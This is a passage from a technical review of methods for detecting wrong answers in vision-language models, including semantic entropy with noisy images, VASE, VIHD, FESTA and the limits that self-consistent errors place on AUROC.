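The choice of blur comes from an analogy with short-sighted people. Someone who can still name an object after taking off their glasses is probably sure of it. Blur also leaves every object in its place, whereas cropping may cut out the thing the question is about. That would change the right answer, so disagreement between samples would no longer indicate uncertainty about the original question.

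### Paraphrases move the answers more than noise does

Varying both inputs at once makes it hard to know which of them causes the disagreement. Ta and colleagues designed a purity test to find out. They write $L$ paraphrases of a question, make $M$ altered copies of the image, and have the model answer all $L \times M$ combinations. After clustering the answers by meaning, they check whether the members of a cluster tend to share a paraphrase or an image. If cluster $c$ has $n_c$ answers, of which $n_c(l)$ come from paraphrase $l$ and $n_c(m)$ from image copy $m$, then

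$$P_T(c) = \frac{\max_l n_c(l)}{n_c}, \qquad P_I(c) = \frac{\max_m n_c(m)}{n_c}$$

are its text purity and image purity. The purity for a whole question is the average over clusters, weighted by size.

Four paraphrases of the question and four noisy copies of the image give sixteen answers. If two of the paraphrases always lead to "pouch" and the other two always lead to "bag", whatever the noise, each cluster has eight answers. Within a cluster, each paraphrase accounts for four answers, so the text purity is 0.5, and each noisy copy accounts for two, so the image purity is 0.25.

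On VILP, text purity was higher in all four models:

| Model | Easy images: text / image purity (%) | Adversarial images: text / image purity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 51.9 / 36.4 | 55.6 / 40.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.6 / 30.4 | 38.3 / 36.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | 46.7 / 37.8 | 48.4 / 41.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 54.5 / 41.0 | 53.9 / 44.8 |

For three of the models, the gap is smaller on the adversarial images, and for Gemma 3 it nearly disappears. For Qwen2.5-VL, it is 15.5 points on both sets of images. Ta and colleagues conclude that a score computed by varying both inputs mostly measures sensitivity to the prompt.

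The test has two weaknesses. Even if all the answers are the same, text purity cannot fall below $1/L$ or image purity below $1/M$, so the two are comparable only if the grid is square. Ta and colleagues don't give the grid's size, though they used eight text variants and eight image variants in a related test. The result must also depend on the strength of the noise. In the related test, they used an embedding model, which represents inputs as points, to measure how far each change moved an image-question pair. On one benchmark, a paraphrase moved the pair by 0.056 on average and slight noise moved it by 0.012. Heavier noise would presumably narrow that gap.

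Zhang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the wording matters a lot. When they changed only the text model that writes the paraphrases, the share of answers their method classified correctly ranged from 51% to 82%. They attribute this to small models failing to preserve the question's meaning and larger ones adding details. But in the same experiments, the method did better with blur and paraphrases together than with either alone. Disagreement caused by rewording may therefore help to find wrong answers even if it reveals little about the picture.

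### Slight noise and prototypes

Visual semantic entropy, the method that Ta and colleagues propose instead, leaves the question alone. It works as follows:

1. Take the model's answer to the original image at temperature 0. This is the answer under test.
2. Make ten copies of the image, each with its own Gaussian noise (standard deviation 20), and draw one answer for each copy at temperature 1.
3. Group the answers into clusters, using a DeBERTa entailment model to measure the distance $d$ between any two of them.
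4. In each cluster, choose as the prototype $p_k$ the answer with the smallest total distance to the other members.
5. Sum the distances between prototypes, with each pair weighted by the shares $w_k$ of its two clusters:

$$U = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

The result is the expected distance between the prototypes of two answers picked at random. Despite the method's name, the formula has no logarithm. Statisticians call this quantity Rao's quadratic entropy, and ecologists use it to measure a habitat's diversity while accounting for how similar its species are.

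Suppose the ten noisy copies yield "pouch" five times, "a small pouch" twice, "bag" twice and "pocket" once, and the two "pouch" answers form one cluster. "Pouch" becomes its prototype because five of the cluster's seven members are exactly that answer. Suppose also that the distance is 0.3 between "pouch" and "bag", and 0.8 between "pocket" and either of them (invented numbers). The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the score is 2 × (0.14 × 0.3 + 0.07 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.8), or 0.23. If the three meanings were "pouch", "umbrella" and "phone", with the same shares and all 0.9 apart, the score would be 0.41, while semantic entropy would be 0.80 in both cases.

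Prototypes also keep differences in wording out of the score. Some text methods average the distance over all pairs of answers, so each pairing of "pouch" with "a small pouch" adds a little uncertainty, even if every answer means the same thing. Here both answers share a prototype, so the difference in wording adds no uncertainty.

Ta and colleagues keep the noise at one low level, whereas VL-Uncertainty increases the blur step by step. They reason that the score should describe the model's uncertainty about the original picture. A heavily altered copy is in effect a different picture, but an average over all the copies would give the model's answer to it the same weight as the other answers.

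However, the method doesn't isolate the uncertainty that comes from perceiving the image. With one answer per copy at temperature 1, two answers may differ because of the noise or because of random word choice, so the score includes both terms of the equation above. Separating the two terms would require several answers per copy.

### Contrasting clean and noisy answers

Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, address a problem with altering medical images. Strong alterations can remove the detail that a diagnosis depends on, while weak ones may have no effect, because medical models often rely on their language prior and make little use of the scan. Their score, vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), therefore compares the answers to a nearly intact image with the answers to one distorted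 by noise.

The model first answers the question ten times at temperature 1. Before each run the method changes the image slightly, with a rotation of up to 10 degrees, for example, or a crop that keeps at least 90% of the area. The clusters of these answers have the distribution $s_{\text{clean}}$. The model then answers the same question about an image with added Gaussian and Poisson noise, which gives $s_{\text{noisy}}$. The entailment judge matches the clusters of the two sets, so that both distributions run over the same list of meanings. In the notation of Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, a framework for comparing such scores,

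$$\text{VASE} = H\big(\operatorname{softmax}\big(s_{\text{clean}} + a\,(s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}})\big)\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $a$ sets the strength of the contrast. Both papers use $a = 1$.

Suppose the clean answers are 80% "right lower lobe" and 20% "right middle lobe", so that $s_{\text{clean}} = (0.8, 0.2)$. If the noisy answers have the same distribution, the difference is zero and the softmax of (0.8, 0.2) is (0.65, 0.35), which has an entropy of 0.65. If the noise reverses the balance, with $s_{\text{noisy}} = (0.3, 0.7)$, the difference is (0.5, −0.5) and the softmax of (1.3, −0.3) is (0.83, 0.17), which has an entropy of 0.45.

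The score falls in the second case because the leading answer depended on the image. Distorting the image made that answer much less common, and the formula adds this drop to its lead. The gap between the two entries grows from 0.6 to 1.6, so the softmax puts more weight on the first. In the first case the noise made no difference, which Liao and colleagues interpret as a sign that the answers came from the language prior. The score is even higher if noise makes the leading answer more common. A model that always answers "right lower lobe" when noise obscures the scan has $s_{\text{noisy}} = (1, 0)$ and a score of 0.69, close to the maximum for two clusters.

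The contrast itself is older. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) used the same idea to change what a model writes. At every step, as *CONCOR* (2026) sets it out, the score of a candidate token $w$ becomes

$$\ell_{\text{CD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_o(w) - \alpha\,\ell_d(w)$$

where $\ell_o$ is its raw score with the original image and $\ell_d$ its raw score with the altered one. VASE applies this formula to finished answers and leaves them as they are. It also applies it to probabilities where the older method uses raw scores, and this has a side effect. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so they are close together by the standards of a softmax, which flattens them. That is why two identical distributions of (0.8, 0.2) get 0.65, when their ordinary semantic entropy is 0.50. Using the logarithms of the probabilities would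 avoid the flattening and give 0.50 and 0.12 in the two cases above, but it would break down whenever a cluster is empty in one of the sets.

### When every answer falls in one cluster

In the extreme case of a language prior, a model gives the same answer whether or not it can make out the image. All the clean and noisy answers then belong to one cluster. Liao and colleagues define the list of meanings as the clusters that occur in either set, so the list has one entry. Its value is $1 + a(1 - 1) = 1$. The softmax of any single number is 1, so the entropy is $-1 \times \log 1 = 0$.

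VASE is zero when every answer agrees. Zero is the lowest possible score, so VASE gives its best rating to the behaviour it is supposed to penalise. VL-Uncertainty and visual semantic entropy are also zero in this case, but they are not designed to penalise such agreement. Liao and colleagues later extended VASE to whole medical reports, under the name UniVRSE, and kept the same definition.

The score also changes abruptly around this case. The table shows what the formula gives with $a = 1$ for various sets of answers:

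| Clean answers | Noisy answers | Semantic entropy of the clean answers | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| All the same | All the same as the clean ones | 0 | 0 |
| All the same | Nine in ten the same, one different | 0 | 0.54 |
| All the same | All different from the clean ones, but the same as each other | 0 | 0.19 |
| All the same | Ten different meanings, one of them the clean one | 0 | 1.89 |

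If even one answer to the noisy image differs, the score rises from 0 to 0.54, because that answer adds a second entry to the list and the softmax gives every entry a substantial share. In the last row, the model gives the same answer every time for the clean scan but widely varying answers once noise hides the detail. This row has by far the highest score in the table, even though the model clearly used the image. Dependence on the image lowers VASE as long as the number of clusters stays the same, but each new meaning among the answers to the noisy image raises it.

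With one clean and one noisy answer, the score is 0 if they match and 0.19 if they don't. A changed answer is therefore treated as a sign of error, contrary to the reasoning behind the method. Gautam and colleagues, who weight the clusters slightly differently, found that VASE was informative even with one answer of each kind. Its AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL on radiology questions was between about 0.59 and 0.75, while that of semantic entropy, computed from a single answer, was 0.50. So a change of answer under noise was a sign of error in that experiment, as Ta and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume.

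The right interpretation should depend on whether the noise hides the image's content. A changed answer suggests that the model was unsure if the content is still easy to make out, but that the model had been using the content if the noise hides it. Yet the two camps use noise of roughly the same strength. Ta and colleagues assume that noise with a standard deviation of 20, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, preserves the content. Liao and colleagues distort their images with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of about 18 on that scale, plus Poisson noise.

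A meta-reviewer at MICCAI, the medical imaging conference that published Liao and colleagues' paper and its reviews, made the related objection that a good image encoder should be robust to small perturbations. A model with such an encoder would give the same answers with and without the perturbations, so the method couldn't distinguish it from a model relying on a language prior.

### Masking visual tokens inside the model

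*VIHD* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) leaves the image unchanged and masks some of the visual tokens in the language model, so there is no noise level to choose. The method measures how much attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier token) the visual tokens receive from the words of an answer in each layer. It then selects the consecutive layers, half of the total, where this attention is strongest. At each step of generating an answer, it finds and masks the 10% of visual tokens that receive the most attention in those layers. Ten answers generated without masking and ten with it give two distributions over shared clusters, as in VASE.

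If the two distributions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, the method averages them, on the grounds that masking was only a weak disturbance. This tends to happen with questions about the type of scan. Otherwise, the method uses the VASE formula to contrast them. In both cases, it then applies a softmax and takes the entropy of the result as the score.

The switch makes the score discontinuous. With ordinary answers of (0.8, 0.2) again, the score rises from 0.65 to 0.67 as masking reduces the leading answer's share from 0.8 to about 0.61. Just below 0.61, the contrast applies and the score drops to 0.59. A slightly larger loss of support therefore counts for the answer instead of against it.

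VIHD needs access to the model's internal layers, so it cannot be used with closed commercial models. Like VASE, it also misses an error that is repeated in every answer. If all twenty answers have the same meaning, the similarity is 1, the average has a single entry and the score is zero.

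## The view that agreement cannot expose an error the model always makes

Plain semantic entropy, VASE and VIHD all score zero when every answer has the same meaning, whether that meaning is right or wrong. Researchers call a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning in every sample a self-consistent error. On this view, no change of formula can detect such an error. A model that always calls a bag a pouch produces the same samples as it would for a real pouch, so any score computed from how the samples agree must also be the same. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they all repeat the wrong answer. The likelihood form of semantic entropy doesn't help either, because it rescales the cluster probabilities to add up to 1, so a single cluster always gets a probability of 1.

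### A ceiling on AUROC

Self-consistent errors limit how high the AUROC of such a score can go. (The calculation below follows from the definition of AUROC and does not come from any of the papers discussed here.) Let $e$ be the share of wrong answers whose samples all agree, and $c$ the same share for right answers. Assume that unanimity gets the lowest score, as it does with semantic entropy, and that a tie counts as half. A randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer then falls into one of three groups:

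| Wrong answer | Right answer | Share of pairs | Credit, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples vary | Either | $1-e$ | 1 |
| Unanimous | Unanimous | $ec$ | ½ |
| Unanimous | Samples vary | $e(1-c)$ | 0 |

Adding up the credit gives

$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-e) + \frac{ec}{2}$$

If 40% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones are unanimous, the highest possible AUROC is 0.60 + 0.18, or 0.78. A score reaches that limit only if it ranks every wrong answer that varies above every right one, so real scores will usually fall short. In the earlier example with six photographs, one of the three wrong answers and two of the three right ones had zero entropy, so the highest possible AUROC was 7/9, which the score reached.

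The assumption about the lowest score matters little. If a score could place unanimous answers anywhere in the ranking, the best position would be above the right answers that vary and below the wrong ones that vary. Only ties would then keep the ceiling below 1, at $1 - ec/2$, or 0.82 in the example. The two shares are less stable, since they depend on the temperature, the number of samples and the entailment judge. They would also change if noisy copies of the image made the answers vary for some of the unanimous errors.

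Refusing doubtful questions runs into the same limit. The strictest possible filter accepts only unanimous answers. With the same $e$ and $c$, a model that gets 70% of questions right gives unanimous right answers to 63% of all questions and unanimous wrong answers to 12%, so its accuracy after this filter is 84%. For a model that gets 40% right, the same filter leaves an accuracy of 60%, although the ceiling on AUROC is 0.78 in both cases.

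### Errors that survive fifteen samples

How much this matters depends on how common such errors are, and the main measurements come from text-only models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take a model's answer at temperature 0 and draw 15 more at temperature 0.5. When the first answer is wrong, they count the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers have the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise.

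Because the temperature is low, this definition includes some errors that the model doesn't always make. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 0.8 and the only other answer 0.2. At a temperature of 1, all fifteen samples repeat the wrong answer about 4% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and all fifteen repeat it about 40% of the time. Some of these errors would therefore not appear in every sample at a temperature of 1, which most of the image studies use.

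Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. They give the counts only in charts, but they report that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, while self-consistent errors stay about as frequent or increase slightly. If so, $e$ rises with model size. For example, a small model might make 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and a large model 10 of each. With $c$ at 0.9, the ceiling falls from 0.86 to about 0.73, even though the large model makes half as many mistakes. That would fit Seifi and colleagues' finding that sampling gets no better at finding errors as vision-language models grow.

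To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of four models on each set of questions. The errors were all self-consistent in one test set and all inconsistent in the other, and both had the same number of errors and the same number of right answers. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
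|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its own answer | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

A probe is a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to detect wrong answers using the model's internal states. These probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

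Semantic entropy does slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent errors, as expected from the formula. If every wrong answer is unanimous, $e$ is 1 and the AUROC is $c/2$, which is below 0.5 unless every right answer is also unanimous. The AUROC was slightly above 0.5 in two of the eight combinations (0.54 at most), presumably because the samples used to compute entropy contained some disagreement that the fifteen did not.

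The contrast for semantic entropy therefore follows largely from the definition. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't use agreement, yet still do worse on self-consistent errors. A model that repeats a mistake evidently also tends to give it a high probability and label it as true.

### How many unanimous answers are wrong

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) write in *Semantic Energy* that in some datasets, nearly half of the questions that get unanimous answers are answered wrongly. Their results for such questions imply an error rate close to half in only one of four cases, 44% for Qwen3-8B on Chinese SimpleQA. The other implied rates are 25% for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, 23% for ERNIE-21B-A3B on Chinese SimpleQA, and 14% for ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA.

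This error rate, the share of unanimous answers that are wrong, also differs from $e$, the share of wrong answers that are unanimous. In the filtering example, the error rate was 16% for the accurate model and 40% for the inaccurate one, although $e$ was 0.4 for both. A high error rate may just mean that the questions were hard, but it is still the figure that matters to a user because it is what remains under the strictest filter.

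*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring $e$, but with only three samples per question. It counts a question as hallucinated if none of the three samples contains the right answer, and calls the error a "ghost" if at least two agree. For instance, one model answered "baseball" all three times when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, but the correct answer is football. Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the hallucinations in three of the four text models, and 16% to 30% in the fourth, Dream.

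These shares overstate $e$, because two matching answers out of three are enough. They also depend heavily on the judge. When Darshan and colleagues required mutual entailment instead of overlapping words, the range fell to 20–56% for the three models and 7–20% for Dream. Repeated refusals can also count as ghosts. In one of their examples, a model replied three times that it could not determine the religion of a cathedral.

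Disagreement distinguished ghosts from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55, and other hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. Darshan and colleagues point out that this gap is partly circular, since agreement defines the groups. They therefore kept the same groups but measured how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. In a stricter test on one model, they used half of 18 samples to assign the groups and the other half to compute the score. The gap remained on two sets of questions and nearly disappeared on the third.

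Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. Of the 347 questions that both Dream and another model, LLaDA, got wrong, 248 were ghosts for LLaDA, but only 67 of those 248 were also ghosts for Dream. When asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers.

A more consistent model is not necessarily safer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures whether a model applies a concept in the same way across related prompts, which is different from agreement between samples. In its medical case study, more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after controlling for benchmark performance.

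### A second model, raw scores and gradients

A remedy has to bring in information that the samples lack. Tan and colleagues take it from a second model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore pass the question and the first model's answer through a second model, train another probe on its internal states, and combine the two:

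$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is chosen on held-out questions. The second model only has to process the answer once, which takes much less compute than sampling answers from that model.

Some of the gain may come from the second model encoding more knowledge. When the first model was Qwen2.5-7B and the second was a model from the same family ten times its size, the best $\lambda$ was 1, which ignores the first model's probe entirely. But a smaller second model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, also raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845, so differences in the models' errors seem to help on their own. The method needs labelled examples and access to both models' internals. A simpler version, which also suits images, compares the answers of several models.

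Ma and colleagues use information that a model computes and then discards. The conversion of its raw scores, or logits, into probabilities keeps only the differences between them. With two candidate tokens, logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, namely 0.88 and 0.12. Ma and colleagues suspect that higher logits indicate material the model trained on more thoroughly. Their score, semantic energy, is

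$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in C}\frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{t=1}^{T_s} z(s_t)$$

where $C$ is a meaning cluster, $n$ the number of samples, $T_s$ the number of tokens in answer $s$, and $z(s_t)$ the logit of its $t$-th token. Low energy means high confidence. If all the answers share a cluster, this is just the negative of their average logit, and it can differ between two questions that both have zero entropy.

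On questions with unanimous answers, semantic energy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, while semantic entropy always has one of 0.50. The improvement is modest, and its basis is uncertain. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective does not make the logits a true measure of confidence. The logits behave like one only because of side effects of how developers initialise and regularise the network.

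Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look at how firmly the model's parameters support an answer. They suppose that a fact learned from many contexts survives small changes to the parameters, while a memorised error depends on an exact setting. To test an answer, they compute its gradient, which describes how the parameters would have to change to make the answer more likely. They restrict it to the last block of the network and to the key name in the answer. They then add random noise to the numerical representation of the question, compute the gradient again, and score the answer by

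$$S = \lVert g\rVert\,\bigl(1-\cos(g, g')\bigr)$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients without and with noise. The score is high if the gradient is large and noise changes its direction.

They tested this on questions where five samples largely agreed. Across two Llama models and three sets of questions, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The samples cannot have fully agreed on every question, though, because the discrete form of semantic entropy would then have scored exactly 0.50. It scored between 0.58 and 0.76, and came within 0.005 of the gradient score in one of the six comparisons.

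There are other reasons for caution. On the full sets of questions, the gradient score beat every rival in all twelve comparisons when answers were graded by semantic similarity, but in only six when they were graded by word overlap. The theory concerns small disturbances, yet the default noise was 8 to 47 times as large as the representation it disturbed. Liew and colleagues interpret the score's stability under such noise as robustness, but it may equally mean that the score measures something other than local sharpness. They also warn that the method may flag rare facts, which a model can know only by memorising them.

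### Questions whose correct answer must change

FESTA, the method of Bhattacharya and colleagues, works on vision-language models without access to their internals. It uses two kinds of altered input. Equivalent inputs, such as a greyscale copy of the picture with a reworded question, should leave the answer unchanged, while complementary inputs should reverse it. If the original question is whether the bag is to the left of the chair, a complementary one is whether it is to the right. Answering yes to both reveals an error, no matter how often the model repeats its yes to the original question.

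Let $\hat y$ be the original answer, $q_{\text{eq}}$ the share of equivalent inputs that still receive it, and $q_{\text{comp}}$ the share of complementary inputs that do. The score is

$$U = -\log q_{\text{eq}} - \log\,(1 - q_{\text{comp}})$$

Both terms are zero for a model that always keeps its answer on equivalent inputs and always changes it on complementary ones. Two models might each keep their answer on 95% of the equivalent inputs. If one also keeps its answer on 90% of the complementary inputs, it scores 0.05 + 2.30, or 2.35, while the other scores 0.10 if it does so on only 5% of them. Resampling the original question would hardly distinguish the two models.

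FESTA averaged 0.86 and 0.88 on the two sets of spatial questions where entropy over sampled options had averaged 0.68 and 0.58. For Gemma-3, the score rose from 0.53 on both sets to 0.81 and 0.88. These averages use 112 altered inputs per question, but using only eight gave 0.84 and 0.85. Replacing FESTA's formula with ordinary entropy lowered the averages to 0.68 and 0.54, probably because entropy is low both for a model that always reverses its answer and for one that never does.

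The question sets were small. Qwen-2.5-VL got 95% of the 100 VSR questions right, so its AUROC of 0.92 there is based on five wrong answers.

More basically, FESTA detects when a model fails to respond to a change, but a model can respond correctly to the change and still be wrong about the picture. If the bag is on the left but the model places it on the right, it will answer no to "left" and yes to "right" and get a low uncertainty score. The main experiments reversed only the question, so a model might pass without using the image if text patterns alone suggest opposite answers. Mirroring the image would be a better check. In a trial with 20 questions and three models, mirroring raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82, although one model did worse.

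FESTA also requires a person or program to identify which change reverses the answer. That is easy for "left" and "right", but "What is she carrying?" has no obvious opposite. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and left free text to future work.

### The errors that do vary

Defenders of sampling can accept this limit and reply that it does not apply to many errors. Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only arbitrary hallucinations, and Tan and colleagues' results support that claim. On inconsistent errors, semantic entropy reached 0.88 without any training, about as high as the probe on a single model.

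The share of errors that persist when the prompt changes varies widely between sets of questions. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 text models on multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt slightly each time, for example by shuffling the options. Most errors persisted on TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, but most were unstable on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, although accuracy was similar. Stability can also differ between models with similar accuracy. Two Llama models each got about 35% of Med-HALT right, but one changed its answer on 61% of the questions and the other on 31%.

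Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detection methods find inconsistency, not incorrectness. But in their results, a score adapted from *SelfCheckGPT* differed significantly between right and wrong answers on two of the three main benchmarks, so inconsistency can be a useful sign of error even though the two are different.

For images, the ceiling can be used to estimate how many errors vary. Since $c$ cannot exceed 1, $e$ is at most $2(1 - \text{AUROC})$. In Seifi and colleagues' study, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 on ScienceQA, so on average no more than about 42% of the wrong answers can have been unanimous, even though multiple choice leaves little room for variation. The limit does not cover other kinds of visual error, such as objects that a model reports because they usually appear together.

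A system could sample first and send only the unanimous answers to a second model. On ScienceQA, the second model would still have to check the answers to more than half of the questions, because all ten samples agreed on them.

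## Does varying the image find errors that plain sampling misses?

Ta and colleagues report that semantic entropy detects wrong answers clearly better when the samples come from slightly altered copies of the image, but Seifi and colleagues find no consistent gain.

### What noise adds on ordinary and misleading pictures

The cleanest test uses A-OKVQA, whose questions about everyday photographs also require common knowledge. Ta and colleagues took its 1,145 validation questions and drew ten samples for each at temperature 1, with and without noise on the image. They did this for ordinary semantic entropy and for the distance between prototypes that visual semantic entropy uses in its place. These are the AUROCs:

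| Model | Semantic entropy, original image | Semantic entropy, noisy copies | Prototype distance, original image | Prototype distance, noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.711 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.762 | 0.798 |

Adding noise raises semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06. Prototypes without noise add only about 0.01, so most of the full method's improvement comes from the noise.

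The paper's largest gain from noise, 0.095 for a rival score called SNNE on Gemma 3, is probably a mistake. The SNNE baselines in that comparison match those listed for the neighbouring model in the main results. If only the baselines are misplaced, noise improved SNNE by 0.046 on Gemma 3 and worsened it by 0.024 on Qwen2.5-VL.

On the other question sets, Ta and colleagues compared only the full method with plain semantic entropy, so the gains below include the effect of the prototypes.

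| Questions | Qwen2.5-VL: plain / full method | Gemma 3: plain / full method |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (1,145) | 0.702 / 0.783 | 0.732 / 0.778 |
| OK-VQA (5,046) | 0.758 / 0.767 | 0.703 / 0.715 |
| MM-Vet (218) | 0.716 / 0.781 | 0.722 / 0.778 |
| VILP (900) | 0.535 / 0.650 | 0.660 / 0.665 |
| VLMs Are Biased (458) | 0.728 / 0.826 | 0.700 / 0.776 |

The full method also led when tested on LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but its lead in AUROC varies a lot. On OK-VQA, by far the largest set, the lead is about 0.01 for three of the four models and 0.06 for LLaVA-NeXT. On MM-Vet it is about 0.06, but with 218 questions, a single AUROC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.07.

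The last two sets contain pictures made to mislead, and three of the four gains on them are large. The exception is Gemma 3 on VILP, with a gain of 0.005. Plain sampling already reached 0.660 for that model, but it was close to guessing for Qwen2.5-VL. Adding noise raised Qwen2.5-VL to about the level Gemma 3 had without it.

Another experiment raises doubts about why noise helps. Ta and colleagues used a segmentation model to find the objects mentioned in the question and answers, then added noise only inside or only outside those regions. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise inside, 0.752 with noise outside and 0.783 with noise everywhere. The last figure matches Qwen2.5-VL's, whose score without noise was 0.711. So noise outside the relevant objects still gives more than half of the full gain. The surroundings may help the model recognise an object, but the noise may also act partly as extra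 randomness, which a higher temperature might supply just as well.

### Medical questions

Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested UniVRSE, their extension of VASE, on four sets of open-ended medical questions. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, then of UniVRSE.

| Questions | MedGemma-4B | LLaVA-Med-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (200) | 0.719 / 0.763 | 0.729 / 0.743 | 0.790 / 0.812 |
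| SLAKE (645) | 0.679 / 0.696 | 0.668 / 0.682 | 0.696 / 0.709 |
| Path-VQA (3,357) | 0.572 / 0.592 | 0.637 / 0.662 | 0.608 / 0.629 |
| MIMIC-Diff-VQA (7,908) | 0.524 / 0.520 | 0.563 / 0.581 | 0.583 / 0.607 |

UniVRSE is ahead of semantic entropy in 11 of 12 cases, but its average gain over all twelve is small, at 0.019. It also draws twenty answers, ten from each of two versions of the image, while semantic entropy apparently draws only ten. In Seifi and colleagues' experiments, going from ten to twenty samples raised semantic entropy's AUROC by about 0.01, which would be half of the gain here.

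The largest gain, 0.044, is also the least reliable. It comes from the smallest set, which has 200 questions, and the default noise level is the one that scored best on those questions with the same model.

An ablation on those questions tests UniVRSE's two changes separately. Mild crops, rotations and brightness changes, without the contrast, moved semantic entropy from 0.7187 to 0.7194. The contrast alone gave 0.744, and the two together gave 0.763. Mild variation of the image therefore had almost no effect by itself, which agrees more with Seifi and colleagues than with Ta and colleagues.

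A preprint from March 2026 claims that a single deterministic pass can entirely replace sampling on medical questions. A single-pass method would need a better signal than the probabilities of the answer's tokens to do this. Liao and colleagues tested simpler single-pass scores based on those probabilities, and the best of them did worse than semantic entropy in all twelve cases (for example, 0.59 against 0.72 for MedGemma on VQA-RAD).

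### No consistent gain over twelve models

Seifi and colleagues tested blur directly on a subset of their questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 with or without blur. Rewording the question gave 0.66, and VL-Uncertainty, which combines blur with rewording, gave 0.67. If anything, variation slightly reduced the share of questions a model could answer with at most 20% errors while refusing the rest. That share was 19% for plain sampling, 18% with blur, 15% with rewording and 14% with VL-Uncertainty.

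Taking more samples barely changed the AUROC. On the Qwen models and a subset of the benchmarks, it was 0.66 with five samples, 0.67 with ten, 0.66 with fifteen and 0.68 with twenty. But the share of answerable questions rose from 18% with five samples to 27% with twenty.

In the main comparison, averaged over all models and question sets, VASE scored 0.71 with five samples, while semantic entropy scored 0.68 with five and 0.71 with ten. VASE needs answers to two versions of the image, and it is unclear whether Seifi and colleagues drew five answers for each version or five in total. If they drew five for each, VASE used ten answers and only tied with semantic entropy. If they drew five in total, VASE matched semantic entropy with half as many answers. They list six runs of the model for VASE, including the answer under test, which suggests five in total, but five answers cannot be split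 evenly between two images.

VASE stayed within 0.02 of ten-sample semantic entropy on multiple choice, sentence-length answers and both versions of MM-Vet, so the results for individual question sets don't show where image variation might be worthwhile.

The two sides agree that VL-Uncertainty usually does not beat plain semantic entropy. In Ta and colleagues' own results, it beats semantic entropy in only 3 of 11 comparisons on A-OKVQA, OK-VQA and MM-Vet. They therefore disagree about altering the image alone.

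### When the photograph itself is bad

One argument for adding noise to the image is that plain sampling may miss uncertainty that comes from the picture. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM-UQBench*, using photographs that blind people had taken and asked questions about. Human annotators had marked why people's answers to each question might differ. Wang and colleagues used these labels to build one set of 150 questions with poor-quality photographs and another of 150 with few problems of any kind. They drew ten samples per question at temperature 0.7, without altering the images.

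Semantic entropy was usually higher for the poor photographs. Its AUROC for telling poor photographs from good ones (not wrong answers from right ones) ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 across nine models, with an average of 0.79. Some of this separation reflects refusals, because a model that can't make out a picture often gives a long explanation of why it can't answer. The third column below shows how well answer length alone separates the two sets, and the fourth gives the best of four sampling-based scores after a correction for length.

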